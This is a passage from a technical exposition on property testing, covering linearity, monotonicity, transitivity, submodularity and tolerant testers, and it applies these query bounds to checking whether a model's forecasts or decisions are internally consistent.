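Each input contributes +1 to this average if f matches the parity and −1 if it doesn't. So c(S) is 1 minus twice the share of inputs on which f and the parity differ. It equals 1 if they agree on every input and 0 if they agree on half. If f is at distance ε from the nearest linear function, the largest coefficient of f is 1 − 2ε.

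Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the average of S(x) · T(x) is 0 when S and T differ, and 1 when they are the same. There are as many parities as inputs, which makes it possible to write h as a sum of parities weighted by their coefficients:

h(x) = Σ c(S) · S(x).

If we square both sides and average over x, the left side becomes 1 because h(x) is always +1 or −1. On the right, products of different parities average to 0, which leaves Σ c(S)². This gives Parseval's identity, Σ c(S)² = 1.

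The last step applies this to the checks. Over all pairs x and y, the average of h(x) · h(y) · h(x ⊕ y) is 1 − 2p, since passing checks contribute +1 and failing checks −1. Replacing each h by its sum of parities gives terms of the form c(S) · c(T) · c(R), each multiplied by the average of S(x) · T(y) · R(x ⊕ y). Because R(x ⊕ y) = R(x) · R(y), this average is the average of S(x) · R(x) times the average of T(y) · R(y). It is 0 unless S, T and R are all the same subset, so

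1 − 2p = Σ c(S)³.

Each cube is at most c(S)² times the largest coefficient, and the squares sum to 1. The sum of the cubes is therefore at most 1 − 2ε, so p ≥ ε.

We can check the formula on the three-bit example. The coefficient at the original parity is 3/4. Four of the others are 1/4 and three are −1/4. The squares sum to 9/16 + 7/16 = 1 and the cubes sum to 28/64, so the formula gives p = 18/64, which matches our count.

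### What a distance of 1% costs

If f differs from every linear function on at least 1% of inputs, at least 1% of the checks fail, so about 300 random checks will find a failure with 95% probability. At three queries each, that takes about 900 queries, regardless of input length.

The true cost is lower when the distance is small, because each check reads three random rows and any one of them may be wrong. Call a row wrong if f differs there from the nearest linear function. A check fails if exactly one of its three rows is wrong, or if all three are. Any two of the three rows are independent, so the expected number of wrong rows in a check is 3ε and the expected number of wrong pairs is 3ε². Writing s for the probability that all three are wrong, a little algebra gives the formula of Bellare and colleagues:

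p = 3ε − 6ε² + 4s.

At a distance of 1%, p is at least 2.94%, so 101 checks, which use 303 queries, are enough. An evaluator who already knew the right linear function and only had to compare it with f on random inputs would need 299 queries, so not knowing the right answers adds only four.

A tester must also reject functions at distances far above 1%, where the bound 3ε − 6ε² is less useful because it peaks at 3/8 when ε is 1/4 and falls to zero at 1/2. The Fourier bound covers the upper end, and together the two bounds show that p is at least 2.94% for every distance of 1% or more. The lowest possible violation rate doesn't always rise with distance, however. Bellare and colleagues showed that the minimum for functions at distance 1/4 or more is 45/128, or about 35%. A function at distance 5/16 can have this rate, which is slightly lower than the rate of any function at distance 1/4.

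Also, p is at most 3ε, because a check can fail only if at least one of its rows is wrong. If 3% of checks fail, the distance is between 1% and 3%. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) formalizes both bounds, up to constant factors.

Rare errors remain as hard to detect as before. For a distance of one in a million, the tester needs about a million checks, or three million queries. *Property Testing with Online Adversaries* (2023) analyses a version with k queries per check, which compares the sum of the answers at k − 1 random inputs with the answer at the sum of those inputs. For small ε, the chance that a check fails is about k times the fraction of wrong rows, but each check also takes k queries, so longer checks don't make rare errors easier to detect.

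Longer checks are useful if the function can change during the test. Arora, Kelman and Meir (2024), in *On Optimal Testing of Linearity*, consider an adversary that can alter t answers after every query. Once it has seen x and y, it can alter the answer at x ⊕ y, so a tester that relies on triples needs a number of queries proportional to t. Longer checks leave the adversary too many possible sums to alter, so on the order of log t + 1/ε queries are enough. Similarly, a language model could fit its last answer to the first two if an evaluator asked all three questions of a check in one conversation. Asking them in separate conversations avoids this.

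For linear functions, an evaluator who can't choose queries is not much worse off. Arora and colleagues describe a tester that receives only random rows and needs on the order of n + 1/ε of them. It tests by learning, using about n rows to identify the only linear function that could fit. The number of queries the three-point test needs does not depend on n.

### Robust characterizations

A set of checks can define a property exactly and still rarely fail on a function that is far from having it. Suppose a linearity tester draws one random input x and one random position i, instead of two random inputs, and checks whether flipping bit i of x changes the answer by f(eᵢ), where eᵢ is the input with a single 1 at position i. A function that passes all these checks is linear, because we can build any input by flipping one bit at a time. But the function that returns 1 only when the first two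 bits are both 1 is at distance 1/4 from linearity, because the parity of the empty subset, which always returns 0, differs from it on a quarter of inputs and no parity does better. The new checks can fail on this function only when i is 1 or 2, and then they fail half the time, so the violation rate is 1/n for n-bit inputs. The three-point test fails 3/8 of the time on the same function.

In Rubinfeld and Sudan's terms, the three-point equation is a robust characterization of linearity, because every function far from linear fails many of its checks. Single-bit-flip checks characterize linearity exactly but not robustly. Unlike the three-point checks, which connect distant rows, they compare only nearby rows, as the neighbouring-year checks do. The table can therefore split into large regions that are each internally consistent and disagree only at their borders.

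An older proof shows how this works without Fourier analysis. Kiwi, Magniez and Santha attribute it to Coppersmith in *Approximate Testing with Error Relative to Input Size*. For each input x, every y gives a value for f(x), namely f(x ⊕ y) − f(y). Let g(x) be the most common of these values. If few checks fail, nearly all the values for each x agree, which can be used to show that g is linear and close to f. The argument depends on x ⊕ y having the same distribution as y, because otherwise the check would read f at points about which the failure rate gives no information.

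The same approach works for polynomials, in arithmetic modulo a prime q. Goldreich (2016), in *Lecture Notes on Low Degree Tests*, presents a test for polynomials of degree at most d in any number of variables, where d is less than q/2. It picks a random starting point x and a random direction h, and queries f at d + 2 evenly spaced points along the line. On any line, a polynomial of degree d reduces to a polynomial of degree d in one variable. Its values at d + 1 points determine the next one, so the last query tests a prediction. For degree 2, the four answers must satisfy

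f(x) − 3f(x + h) + 3f(x + 2h) − f(x + 3h) = 0.

For distance ε and degree d, the violation rate is at least ε/2 or a constant divided by d², whichever is smaller. At a distance of 1%, if ε/2 is the smaller, about 600 checks suffice, regardless of the number of variables. Modulo 2, a line has too few points for this method, and the number of queries has to grow exponentially with the degree.

A functional equation relates a function's values at connected inputs. Examples are linearity and the addition formula for the tangent, which gives tan(x + y) from tan x and tan y. Rubinfeld (1994), in *On the robustness of functional equations*, studied when such equations are robust. An equation must be known before it can be tested, and *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) notes that for over four decades experts had to find by hand the identities that recover f(x) from the function's values at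 random related inputs. An evaluator is unlikely to find such an identity for the value of chess positions, but probability theory supplies a candidate for forecasts.

### Additivity of probabilities

If two events can't both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. This is the forecasting rule that most resembles linearity. Suppose exactly one of twenty candidates will win an election. An event such as "candidate 3, 7 or 12 wins" is a subset of the candidates, which can be written as a string of twenty bits, and its true probability is the sum of those candidates' probabilities of winning. There are about a million such events.

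The resemblance is inexact because additivity applies only to disjoint events. Two random subsets of twenty candidates are disjoint about 0.3% of the time. The evaluator could instead assign each candidate at random to A, B or neither, but then A and B would have about seven members each and their union about thirteen. The union would come from a different part of the table than A and B, so the condition behind Coppersmith's argument would fail. Assigning every candidate to A, B or C and requiring the three probabilities to sum to one gives all three queries the same distribution, but a model that answers 1/3 to everything passes every such check. The theorems on linear functions don't establish how robust either version is.

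Additivity is easier to analyse for ranges of a single quantity. Suppose a model gives the probability that the 10,000th person to climb Everest will do so between date a and date b, for any two of the 3,650 dates in a ten-year period. This makes about 6.7 million questions. For any three dates in order, the answers must satisfy

f(a, b) + f(b, c) = f(a, c).

If each check uses three different dates drawn at random, the violation rate is at least the distance, as it is for linear functions, and the proof is shorter. The proof uses one date as a hub and defines a second answer g for each range from the model's answers for the two ranges that connect its endpoints to the hub. If the hub lies inside the range, g is the sum of those two answers. If it lies outside, g is the answer for the longer connecting range minus the answer for the shorter one. The new answers are additive everywhere because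 g for the range from a to c equals G(c) − G(a), where G(t) is the model's probability for the range between the hub and t, negated if t comes before the hub.

For a given range, f and g differ exactly when the check on its two endpoints and the hub fails. Averaged over all hubs, they differ on a share p of the ranges that don't end at the hub and on none of those that do. At least one hub therefore gives an additive table that differs from the model's on at most a share p of the ranges, so ε ≤ p. About 300 checks, or 900 queries, will detect a distance of 1% among the 6.7 million answers with 95% probability.

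This guarantee covers only additivity. The repaired answers may include negative numbers, so the distance from a table of valid probabilities could be greater than p.

### Rounded answers and real numbers

Models often give probabilities in whole percentages, and rounding alone can break an exact rule. Bellare and colleagues use an example by Coppersmith to show how much this can matter. His function rounds each number to the nearest multiple of three, in arithmetic modulo 99. It agrees with the identity function on only a third of the inputs, and no other linear function does better, so its distance is 2/3. But only 2/9 of the three-point checks fail, because the rounding errors often cancel. The bound p ≥ ε therefore doesn't extend from bits to other kinds of answers. A weaker bound holds in any finite group, a general setting for addition, where a function at distance 1/3 or more fails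 at least 2/9 of the checks.

Allowing a tolerance is more practical, and the argument for date ranges extends to this case without any loss. If all but a share p of the checks balance to within 2 percentage points, then for at least one hub, all but a share p of the model's answers are within 2 points of an exactly additive table.

Linearity is harder to test for functions on the integers. Kiwi and colleagues split the problem into two steps. They first show that a function that approximately passes most checks is close to one that approximately passes all of them, which they call robustness. They then show that this second function is close to one that obeys the rule exactly, which they call stability. The second step goes back to a question by Stanisław Ulam, which Donald Hyers answered in 1941 for errors of constant size.

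The combined guarantee has large constants. If a share r of the checks are off by more than a fixed amount β, some linear function is within 34β of the program's answers on all but a share 64r of the inputs, but only over a smaller range of inputs than the checks cover. With β at 2 percentage points, 34β is 68 points, which would be useless for probabilities. These constants come from the proof, and actual programs may behave much better.

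The tolerance may grow with the size of the input, but it must grow more slowly than the input does. For positive x, let f(x) = x · log₂(x + 1). The error f(x + y) − f(x) − f(y) is never more than x + y, so it stays within a tolerance proportional to the input size. But f(x)/x is about 10 at x = 1,000 and about 20 at x = 1,000,000, so no single linear function is close to f at both points.

Real inputs cause a different difficulty, because there is no uniform distribution over all real numbers. If x and y are drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution, their sum has twice the variance, so the third query of a check comes from a different distribution than the other two. Fleming and Yoshida address this in *Distribution-Free Testing of Linear Functions on R^n* (2019). Their tester computes what f should be inside a small ball around the origin, where adding points barely changes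 their distribution. It extends these values to an additive function g on the whole space, using the fact that g(ax) = a · g(x) for every fraction a. It then compares f with g on inputs from whatever distribution the evaluator cares about. The tester needs samples from this distribution but no other knowledge of it.

Fleming and Yoshida's tester computed each value of g several times to make sure it was correct, which increased the number of queries by a factor of log(1/ε). Arora and colleagues noticed that this was unnecessary, because the tester can reject a function with a correct value of g at just one input where f and g differ, and errors elsewhere do no harm. Their version needs on the order of 1/ε queries, and the same change gives a tester for real polynomials of degree d with on the order of d⁵ + d²/ε queries. Both testers count any difference between f and g as an error, however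 small, so a function that rounds its answers could be far from linear by their measure. *Low Degree Testing over the Reals* (2022) gives an additivity tester that is robust against noise, mainly for distributions with most inputs within a known distance of the origin.

The same problem with distributions arises for bits. If each bit of x and y is 1 with probability 10%, each bit of x ⊕ y is 1 with probability 18%. *Biased Linearity Testing in the 1% Regime* (2025) studies linearity tests for this kind of distribution. In *Tolerant Linearity Testing and Locally Testable Codes*, Kopparty and Saraf give a more general condition on the distribution under which a constant number of queries is enough to estimate the distance.

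### Individual answers

A robust rule lets an evaluator draw a conclusion about a whole table from a few hundred local checks, but only about the share of answers that would have to change to satisfy the rule. If a table of 2³⁰ rows passes 101 three-point checks, the evaluator can rule out a distance of 1% or more with 95% confidence. Up to ten million rows could still be wrong, and the checks do not show whether a particular row is one of them. A model with exactly one wrong answer fails about three checks in a billion.

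A failed check narrows the fault down to three rows but doesn't show which of them is wrong. The nearest linear function also may not be the true one. A model that computed the wrong parity perfectly would pass every check and give the wrong answer on half of all inputs. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) shows that if f differs from the nearest linear function on at most a fraction ε of inputs, two further queries can recover that function's value at any chosen input with probability at least 1 − 2ε. The recovered value is still wrong if the linear function is wrong at that input.

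## Testing order rules such as monotone forecasts and transitive preferences

Each check in the three-point test connects distant rows, so the test finds faults anywhere in the table. To test a rule about order, the evaluator must choose which rows to compare, and with a poor choice can miss a fault that affects half the table.

Suppose a model forecasts how many people will have climbed Everest by each of N dates. The forecasts must never fall, and any two dates make a check. Consider two faulty series:

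N/2 + 1, …, N, 1, …, N/2

2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, …, N, N − 1

The first series is a longer version of Model B, with the same distance of 1/2. The second also has a distance of 1/2, because each of its N/2 swapped pairs needs one change. Suppose N is a million. If each check compares neighbouring dates, only one of the 999,999 possible checks fails on the first series, but about half fail on the second. If each check compares two random dates, about half fail on the first series and one in 999,999 fails on the second.

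Checking both neighbouring pairs and random pairs isn't enough either. If we take a correct series, divide it into blocks of 1,000 forecasts and swap the blocks in adjacent pairs, the distance is again 1/2, but only about 1 in 2,000 neighbouring pairs and 1 in 1,000 random pairs are out of order.

### A binary search for each entry

Ergün, Kannan and colleagues (1999), in *Spot-Checkers*, looked for ways to check a program's output in much less time than it takes to read it. Their test for sorted lists compares entries at every scale. Applied to the forecasts, it works like this:

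1. Pick a date i at random and query its forecast v.
2. Search for v as if the series were in order. Query the middle date, continue in the earlier half if v is smaller than the forecast there, and continue in the later half if v is larger.
3. Halve the remaining range in the same way until the search finds v or has no dates left. Reject if it doesn't end at date i.

Forecasts may repeat, which would make the search ambiguous. Lecture slides from MIT resolve this by attaching the date to each forecast and treating the earlier of two equal forecasts as smaller. A consistent series then always passes, so the test has one-sided error.

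Lecture notes from MIT give a short proof that the test works. A date is good if the search for its forecast ends there. If i < j are good dates and k is the last date that both searches query, then i ≤ k ≤ j. Both searches end in the right place, so f(i) ≤ f(k) ≤ f(j), which means the forecasts at the good dates are in order. We can therefore repair the series by replacing the forecast at each bad date with the one at the nearest good date before it, or after it if there is none before. If making the series monotone requires changing at least a share ε of the forecasts, at least a share ε of the dates must be bad, so a search for the forecast at a randomly chosen date fails with probability at least ε.

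A forecast for every minute of the next 23 months has about a million entries. Each search queries at most 20 dates, including i. At ε = 0.05, the probability that 60 searches all pass is at most 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, so about 1,200 queries are enough to detect inconsistency with 95% probability.

The test can be non-adaptive, so an evaluator can choose all the queries in advance and send them in one batch. This works because, in a consistent series, the sequence of dates that a search for date i checks depends only on i, and a search departs from that sequence only if it finds a contradiction.

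The table shows how often each kind of check fails on the two faulty series when N is a million.

| Check | Two halves swapped | Neighbours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring dates | 1 in 999,999 | about 1 in 2 |
| Two random dates | about 1 in 2 | 1 in 999,999 |
| One binary search | about 1 in 2 | about 1 in 2 |

### Why the cost grows with the logarithm of N

The two series are the extremes of a larger family. Let N be 2²⁰, number the dates from 0, and write each number as 20 bits. In a correct series, flipping the first bit of every date before looking up its forecast swaps the two halves, while flipping the last bit swaps neighbours. The other 18 bits give swaps at the scales in between. A tester has to check all 20 scales because any of the bits could have been flipped.

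*Adaptive Lower Bound for Testing Monotonicity on the Line* (Belovs, 2018) turns this into a proof that covers adaptive testers with two-sided error. To notice a flip of bit j, a tester must query two dates whose numbers first differ at bit j. Among m dates, such pairs exist for at most m − 1 bits, so ten queries cover at most nine of the 20 bits. Belovs puts random gaps between the forecasts so that individual values reveal almost nothing about the flip. The number of queries must therefore grow in proportion to log N. For non-adaptive testers with one-sided error, *Finding monotone patterns in sublinear time* (2019) gives an explicit lower bound of 0.9 log₂ N, or 18 queries for a million entries.

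For smaller distances, Belovs divides the series into about 1/(2ε) blocks and hides the flip in only one of them. The tester must search every block at every scale, which requires on the order of log(εN)/ε queries. Belovs also improves the tester of Ergün and colleagues to match this bound, so the number of queries needed is known up to a constant factor.

These lower bounds assume that the model can give very many different answers. In Belovs's construction, the values for a million dates range up to about 10⁷⁸. Real forecasts often take far fewer values. If only t different values occur, a tester by Pallavoor and colleagues, which Belovs describes, needs on the order of (log t)/ε queries. Probabilities in whole percentages take at most 101 values, so log₂ t is at most about 7, and a longer series doesn't require more queries. For yes/no answers, on the order of 1/ε queries are enough.

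### Reusing answers

An evaluator who queries m dates can compare all m(m − 1)/2 pairs of answers without further queries. Drawing a new pair of dates for every check would give only m/2 comparisons from the same number of queries.

For the series with swapped neighbours, the violation rate p for random pairs is about one in a million. Finding a failure with 95% probability takes three million separate pairs, or six million queries, which is six times the length of the series. If the evaluator instead queries m random dates and compares them all, the expected number of failures is about pm²/2. It reaches one at

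m = √(2/p),

or about 1,400 queries, and 95% detection takes √(6/p), or about 2,450. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sublinear Notes* use the birthday paradox to explain the square root, with the series 3, 2, 1, 6, 5, 4, … as the example. Two people in a small group often share a birthday because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size. None of this conflicts with the lower bound of 1/(3ε) queries, because the distance of these series is large even though failing pairs are rare.

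The saving disappears if a few dates cause all the failures. Suppose the forecasts for the first 0.05% of dates are higher than all the later ones. About one random pair in 1,000 fails, but every failing pair includes one of those early dates, so the sample must contain at least one of them to detect a failure. A 95% chance of that takes about 6,000 queries, the same number needed to test 3,000 separate pairs. If the same fraction p of pairs failed but the failures were spread evenly over the dates, about 77 queries would be enough.

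Comparing all the pairs is always worthwhile, but they aren't independent checks. A thousand answers form 499,500 pairs. If none of them contradict each other, applying the rule of three to that number would give an upper limit on p of 6 in a million. But if the failures might be concentrated on a few dates, the answers only support a limit of about 6 in 1,000, the same as 500 separate pairs.

Comparing all pairs also helps an evaluator who can't choose the dates. *Sublinear-Time Computation in the Presence of Online Erasures* (2021) describes a tester that queries random positions, compares every pair and needs on the order of √r/ε queries if the series contains at most r different values. For whole percentages, √r is about 10, not much more than the logarithm, which is about 7. Random sampling works here because the order rule, unlike the negation rule, applies to every pair.

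### Adding an offence

Many order rules involve several features at once. Suppose each of n yes/no features records whether a defendant has committed a particular offence, and a model f outputs 1 to refuse bail or 0 to grant it. Adding an offence must never make bail more likely, a rule that Fluri and colleagues also checked. This rule requires f to be monotone, meaning that f(x) ≤ f(y) whenever y includes every offence in x. The 2ⁿ possible inputs are the corners of an n-dimensional hypercube, whose edges join inputs that differ in one feature.

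The edge tester draws a random edge and rejects if adding the offence changes the answer from 1 to 0. Goldreich, Goldwasser, Lehman and Ron introduced it in 1998. Its violation rate is at least ε/n. To prove this, we take the features one at a time and swap the two answers on every failing edge along the current feature. This repairs all the edges along that feature and never increases the number of failing edges along any other. After n rounds the function is monotone, and we have changed at most two answers for each edge that failed originally. At least ε2ⁿ answers must have changed, so at least ε2ⁿ⁻¹ of the n2ⁿ⁻¹ edges failed originally.

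With 300 features and ε = 1%, at least one edge in 30,000 violates monotonicity, and 180,000 queries will find a violation with 95% probability. The table has 2³⁰⁰ rows, but the number of queries needed grows only with the number of features.

Adding several offences at once can be more efficient. Suppose a model refuses bail exactly when the defendant has not committed offence 1. This model is at distance 1/2 from monotone, but a random edge reveals the fault only if it involves offence 1, which happens with probability 1/n. If the tester adds √n random offences, the probability rises to about 1/√n. Adding many more than √n isn't useful, because nearly all inputs have n/2 offences, give or take a few multiples of √n, and adding that many usually leads outside this range.

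It is hard to prove that jumps work for every function that is far from monotone, because a jump can pass over a failing edge and land on an input where the answer is 1 again. Chakrabarty and Seshadhri proved in 2013 that about n^(7/8) queries are enough for a fixed ε. Chen, Servedio and Tan reduced this to n^(5/6), and Khot, Minzer and Safra reduced it to about √n. Black, Chakrabarty and Seshadhri (2022) report in *Directed Isoperimetric Theorems for Boolean Functions on the Hypergrid* that this last tester, which is non-adaptive and has one-sided error, uses √n/ε² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors.

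The proofs use directed isoperimetric inequalities. An ordinary isoperimetric inequality gives a minimum boundary size for a set of a given size. The directed version counts only the boundary edges on which adding a feature lowers the answer, and relates them to the function's distance from monotone. According to *Directed Hypercube Routing, a Generalized Lehman-Ron Theorem, and Monotonicity Testing* (2024), the simplest directed inequality leads directly to testers using on the order of n queries, and the strongest leads to testers using on the order of √n.

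The newer tester's query count grows more slowly with n than the edge tester's, but faster as ε shrinks. Ignoring constants and logarithms, √n/ε² is smaller than the edge tester's n/ε only if the distance ε is above 1/√n, which is about 6% for 300 features. At a distance of 1%, the newer tester needs about 173,000 queries by these formulas and the edge tester needs 30,000, so the edge tester is the better choice when faults are rare.

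The √n result also applies only to yes/no answers. If the model gives a probability or a score, the edge tester still needs only on the order of n/ε queries. For models with r possible answers, Belovs cites a lower bound that grows with the smaller of n and r². If a model has 300 features and answers in whole percentages, r² is about 10,000, so the bound grows with n and rules out a √n tester. Features can also be counts, such as the number of previous convictions. If each of n features takes s ordered values, a tester needs on the order of (n log s)/ε queries, which combines the query counts for the hypercube and for a series of dates.

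### Adaptive testers need almost √n queries

For ten years after Khot, Minzer and Safra's result, nobody knew whether an adaptive tester could use fewer queries. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries* that it can't use many fewer. For every constant c > 0, there is a distance ε at which any tester needs at least on the order of n^(1/2 − c) queries, even if it is adaptive and allowed two-sided error. The best previous lower bound for adaptive testers was about n^(1/3).

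Like the proof with Models U and V, this proof uses two distributions that are hard to tell apart, one of monotone functions and one of functions most of which are far from monotone. It builds on a 2016 construction by Belovs and Blais. In simplified form, we draw 2^√n random lists of √n features each, and say that an input satisfies a list if all the features on it are "yes". An input with half its features set to "yes" satisfies one list on average, and exactly one about 37% of the time. The inputs that satisfy the same single list form a region, and each region has a secret feature chosen at random. Within a region, the answer is the value of the secret feature in the monotone version and the opposite value in the other. Outside the regions, the answer is 0 for inputs that satisfy no list and 1 for those that satisfy two or more.

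To tell the versions apart, a tester has to find two inputs in the same region that differ in the secret feature. It can't switch many more than √n features from "yes" to "no" at once, because one of them would probably be on the region's list. Nor can it switch many more than √n from "no" to "yes" without leaving the range that contains most inputs. The tester therefore seems able to try only about √n of the n features with each query, which suggests that √n queries are necessary.

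However, the tester can use about n^(1/4) queries to identify n^(3/4) features that are not on the list. It can then switch n^(3/4) other features to "yes" in a single query, and switch the identified ones to "no" to stay in the usual range. Another n^(1/4) such queries try nearly all the features, so this construction can't prove a bound better than n^(1/4). In 2017, Chen, Waingarten and Xie obtained n^(1/3) by dividing each region again with lists whose features must all be "no". This also limits how many features the tester can switch to "yes", but a more elaborate version of the tester's strategy still works.

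Chen and colleagues use multilevel Talagrand functions, which alternate the two kinds of list over 2ℓ levels, with a single secret feature for the whole function. In the version that is far from monotone, each of the smallest regions returns either the secret feature or its opposite, chosen by a coin flip. In the monotone version, each returns a constant 0 or 1. The shortcuts are faster because they switch the same safe features in many regions. This works when every region has its own secret feature, but when all regions share one, trying the same feature again in another region doesn't help.

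With 2ℓ levels, the lower bound is about n^(1/2 − 1/(4ℓ + 2)). The exponent is 1/3 for two levels, 2/5 for four and 0.476 for twenty. But each additional level reduces the share of inputs that reach one of the smallest regions, so the distance from monotone shrinks exponentially with ℓ. The theorem therefore doesn't give √n for a fixed ε, and Chen and colleagues left open whether a better construction could. They proved a lower bound of √n, up to logarithmic factors, for testers that send their queries in a fixed number of batches.

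For 300 features, √n is only about 17, so these bounds shouldn't discourage an evaluator. They mainly show that choosing queries adaptively won't save much. Adaptivity does help if the evaluator doesn't know in which direction each feature should push the answer. The property to test is then unateness, which means that the function is monotone once some of the features are reversed. Chen and colleagues cite bounds of about n queries for non-adaptive testers with one-sided error and n^(2/3) for adaptive ones. With 300 features, that is about 300 queries compared with 45, ignoring constants.

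### Transitive preferences

If a model scores each item separately, ranking the items by score can't produce a cycle. Cycles can appear when the model compares two items at a time. It might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is called a cyclic triple. With k items there are k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, each of them one row of the table. The answers are transitive (they fit a single ranking) exactly when there are no cyclic triples. Each check therefore takes three queries, one for each pair in a triple.

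When the number of items k is large, even the least consistent model passes about three out of four transitivity checks, because at most about a quarter of all triples can be cyclic. This limit corresponds to the maximum density in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026). A model that answers by coin flip produces the same fraction of cyclic triples on average.

*Unavoidable patterns* (Fox and Sudakov, 2008) shows that if the answers about k items contain t cyclic triples, reversing at most 27√(kt) answers makes them transitive. Answers that are far from any ranking must therefore contain many cyclic triples. The proof builds a ranking much as the sorting algorithm quicksort does. It picks an item v that is in few cyclic triples and has at least k/6 wins and k/6 losses, then places the items that beat v above it and the others below. An answer conflicts with this placement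 only if an item below v beats an item above v, and those two items then form a cyclic triple with v. Since v is in few cyclic triples, few answers need reversing. The proof repeats this within each part until the parts are small enough to order arbitrarily.

At a distance of ε, at least about εk²/2 answers need reversing. Combining this with the theorem gives p ≥ ε²/486 for random triples. The number of checks therefore doesn't depend on the number of items, but it can grow with 1/ε². At a distance of 1%, the guarantee requires about 15 million checks, or 44 million queries. These numbers are large mostly because of the constant, which Fox and Sudakov did not seriously try to optimize.

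Another example from the paper shows that the square itself is unavoidable. The items are split into 22 equal groups, and the groups are ranked consistently. Each group contains three equal blocks that beat each other in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors. The distance is about 1%. A random triple is cyclic only if all three items come from the same group (probability 1/484) and from different blocks within that group (probability 2/9). So p is about 1 in 2,200, and 95% detection takes about 20,000 queries.

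Reusing answers helps here too, although each comparison is now a query. An evaluator who asks for all 300 comparisons among 25 items can check 2,300 triples, of which about one is cyclic on average in this example. Drawing each triple separately would take about 6,500 queries to find the same expected number.

These results treat all comparisons as equally important. If users mostly ask about a few particular pairs, the evaluator may want to measure distance by the share of requests that would need a different answer. *Distribution-Free Testing of Decision Lists with a Sublinear Number of Queries* (2024) shows that the number of queries needed then depends on the number of items, k. If all requests fall within separate cyclic triples, a sampled request reveals two items of a triple but not which of the other k − 2 items is the third. A tester with one-sided error needs at least on the order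 of √k queries. The paper also gives a tester that needs on the order of √k/ε queries. It sorts about √k random items and uses them to divide the others into blocks, placing an item in its block by binary search when needed.

### Diminishing returns

Some rules concern how fast an answer changes. Suppose a model estimates how much information a set of sensors provides about a building. Adding a particular sensor to a large set should provide no more new information than adding it to a smaller set contained in it. A function that obeys this rule is submodular. Seshadhri and Vondrák (2010), in *Is submodularity testable?*, studied a tester that picks a random set S and two further sensors i and j, and checks whether

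f(S + i) + f(S + j) ≥ f(S) + f(S + i + j).

The four sets in this check form a square, and a function is submodular if every square passes. Squares are as natural a check for submodularity as single edges are for monotonicity, but they can fail much less often. If a function of 300 features is at distance 1% from monotone, at least one edge in 30,000 must violate monotonicity. Seshadhri and Vondrák constructed functions at distance ε from submodular in which less than an ε^4.8 fraction of squares fail, if n is large enough. At a distance of 1%, that is fewer than one square in four billion.

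This happens because lowering f(S) to fix one failing square may break others. Lowering the answer for every subset of S by the same amount fixes the square without breaking any, but S can have a huge number of subsets. In one example, a single square fails and any repair must change about 2^(n/2) answers. Seshadhri and Vondrák also proved that checking random squares still finds the fault with (1/ε)^O(√n log n) queries, where O hides a constant factor. This is far fewer than 2ⁿ, but it grows faster than any fixed power of n.

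A tester for monotonicity only needs to look for pairs of answers that contradict each other, because any set of answers that doesn't fit a monotone function contains such a pair. For submodularity, however, Seshadhri and Vondrák found an exponentially large set of answers that fits no submodular function, even though removing any one of them leaves a set that does.

Palit and Yoshida (2026) proved in *Submodularity Is Barely Testable* that no tester can avoid the exponential growth. For any ε below 10⁻⁸, every tester needs at least 2^(√n/5) queries, even with adaptive queries and two-sided error. With n = 300 features, this bound is only 11 queries, while the general bound of 1/(3ε) is already about 33 million at ε = 10⁻⁸. At that ε, the new bound becomes the larger of the two at about 16,000 features, and it exceeds a trillion queries at 40,000.

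Each function in this proof differs from a submodular function on a quarter of all inputs, but only by 2^(1 − n), so an evaluator who allows any realistic rounding error would accept it. Palit and Yoshida point out that the problem is much easier if distance measures the size of the errors instead of the number of wrong answers. For functions with values between 0 and 1, Blais and Bommireddi gave testers for this kind of distance whose number of queries doesn't depend on n.

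## Testing models that are nearly but not fully consistent

Almost no real model is perfectly consistent, and an ordinary tester doesn't guarantee either verdict on a model that comes close. For example, the linearity test with 101 three-point checks rejects a function at distance 1% from linear with 95% probability. A function at distance 0.5% fails about 78% of the time and one at distance 0.1% about 26% of the time, so the verdict on either depends partly on which points the test happens to draw. Adding checks doesn't help, because with 1,000 of them the function at distance 0.1% fails 95% of the time, even though 99.9% of its answers fit a linear function.

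### Two thresholds instead of one

In *Tolerant Property Testing and Distance Approximation*, Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld (2004) replaced the single threshold with two. A tolerant tester accepts every function whose distance from consistency is at most ε₁ and rejects every function whose distance is at least ε₂, each with probability at least 2/3. It may give either verdict for distances between the thresholds. An ordinary tester is the special case in which ε₁ is zero.

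Ordinary testers often already tolerate a small share of wrong answers. If each query, taken alone, is equally likely to be any row, then m queries include a wrong row with probability at most m times the share of wrong rows. The linearity test above makes 303 queries, so a function with one wrong answer in 3,030 passes at least 90% of the time. *Junta Distance Approximation with Sub-Exponential Queries*, by Iyer, Tal and Whitmeyer (2021), notes that tolerating a larger share usually takes an entirely new algorithm.

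Tolerant testing is essentially the same problem as estimating the distance. For example, if ε₁ is 1% and ε₂ is 5%, an evaluator who can estimate the distance to within 2 percentage points only has to compare the estimate with 3%.

We can also use a tolerant tester to estimate distance, with a method similar to binary search. The distance of a yes/no function from monotone is at most 1/2, because both constant functions are monotone and one of them matches at least half of its answers. We divide the range from 0 to 1/2 into thirds and run the tester with the two inner boundaries as ε₁ and ε₂. If it accepts, the distance is probably below ε₂ and we discard the top third. If it rejects, we discard the bottom third. Eight rounds narrow the range to less than 2 percentage points, provided that we repeat each test enough times to make it reliable. According to *Testing k-Monotonicity* (2016),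 estimating the distance to within ε this way multiplies the number of queries only by about log(1/ε).

### Estimating the violation rate

The violation rate p is much easier to estimate than the distance. The evaluator draws m independent checks and records the share p̂ that fail. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that this share is off by t or more:

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2mt²).

To prove the bound, we score each check 1 if it fails and 0 if it passes, and let D be the total score minus its expected value, mp. The share p̂ is too high by at least t when D ≥ mt. For any s > 0, this is equivalent to e^(sD) ≥ e^(smt), and by Markov's inequality its probability is at most the expected value of e^(sD) divided by e^(smt). Since the checks are independent, that expected value is a product of m factors, one per check. Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most e^(s²/8) for any score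 between 0 and 1. The bound is then e^(ms²/8 − smt), which is smallest at s = 4t, where it equals e^(−2mt²). The same bound holds for a share that is too low by at least t, so the probability of an error of at least t in either direction is at most 2e^(−2mt²).

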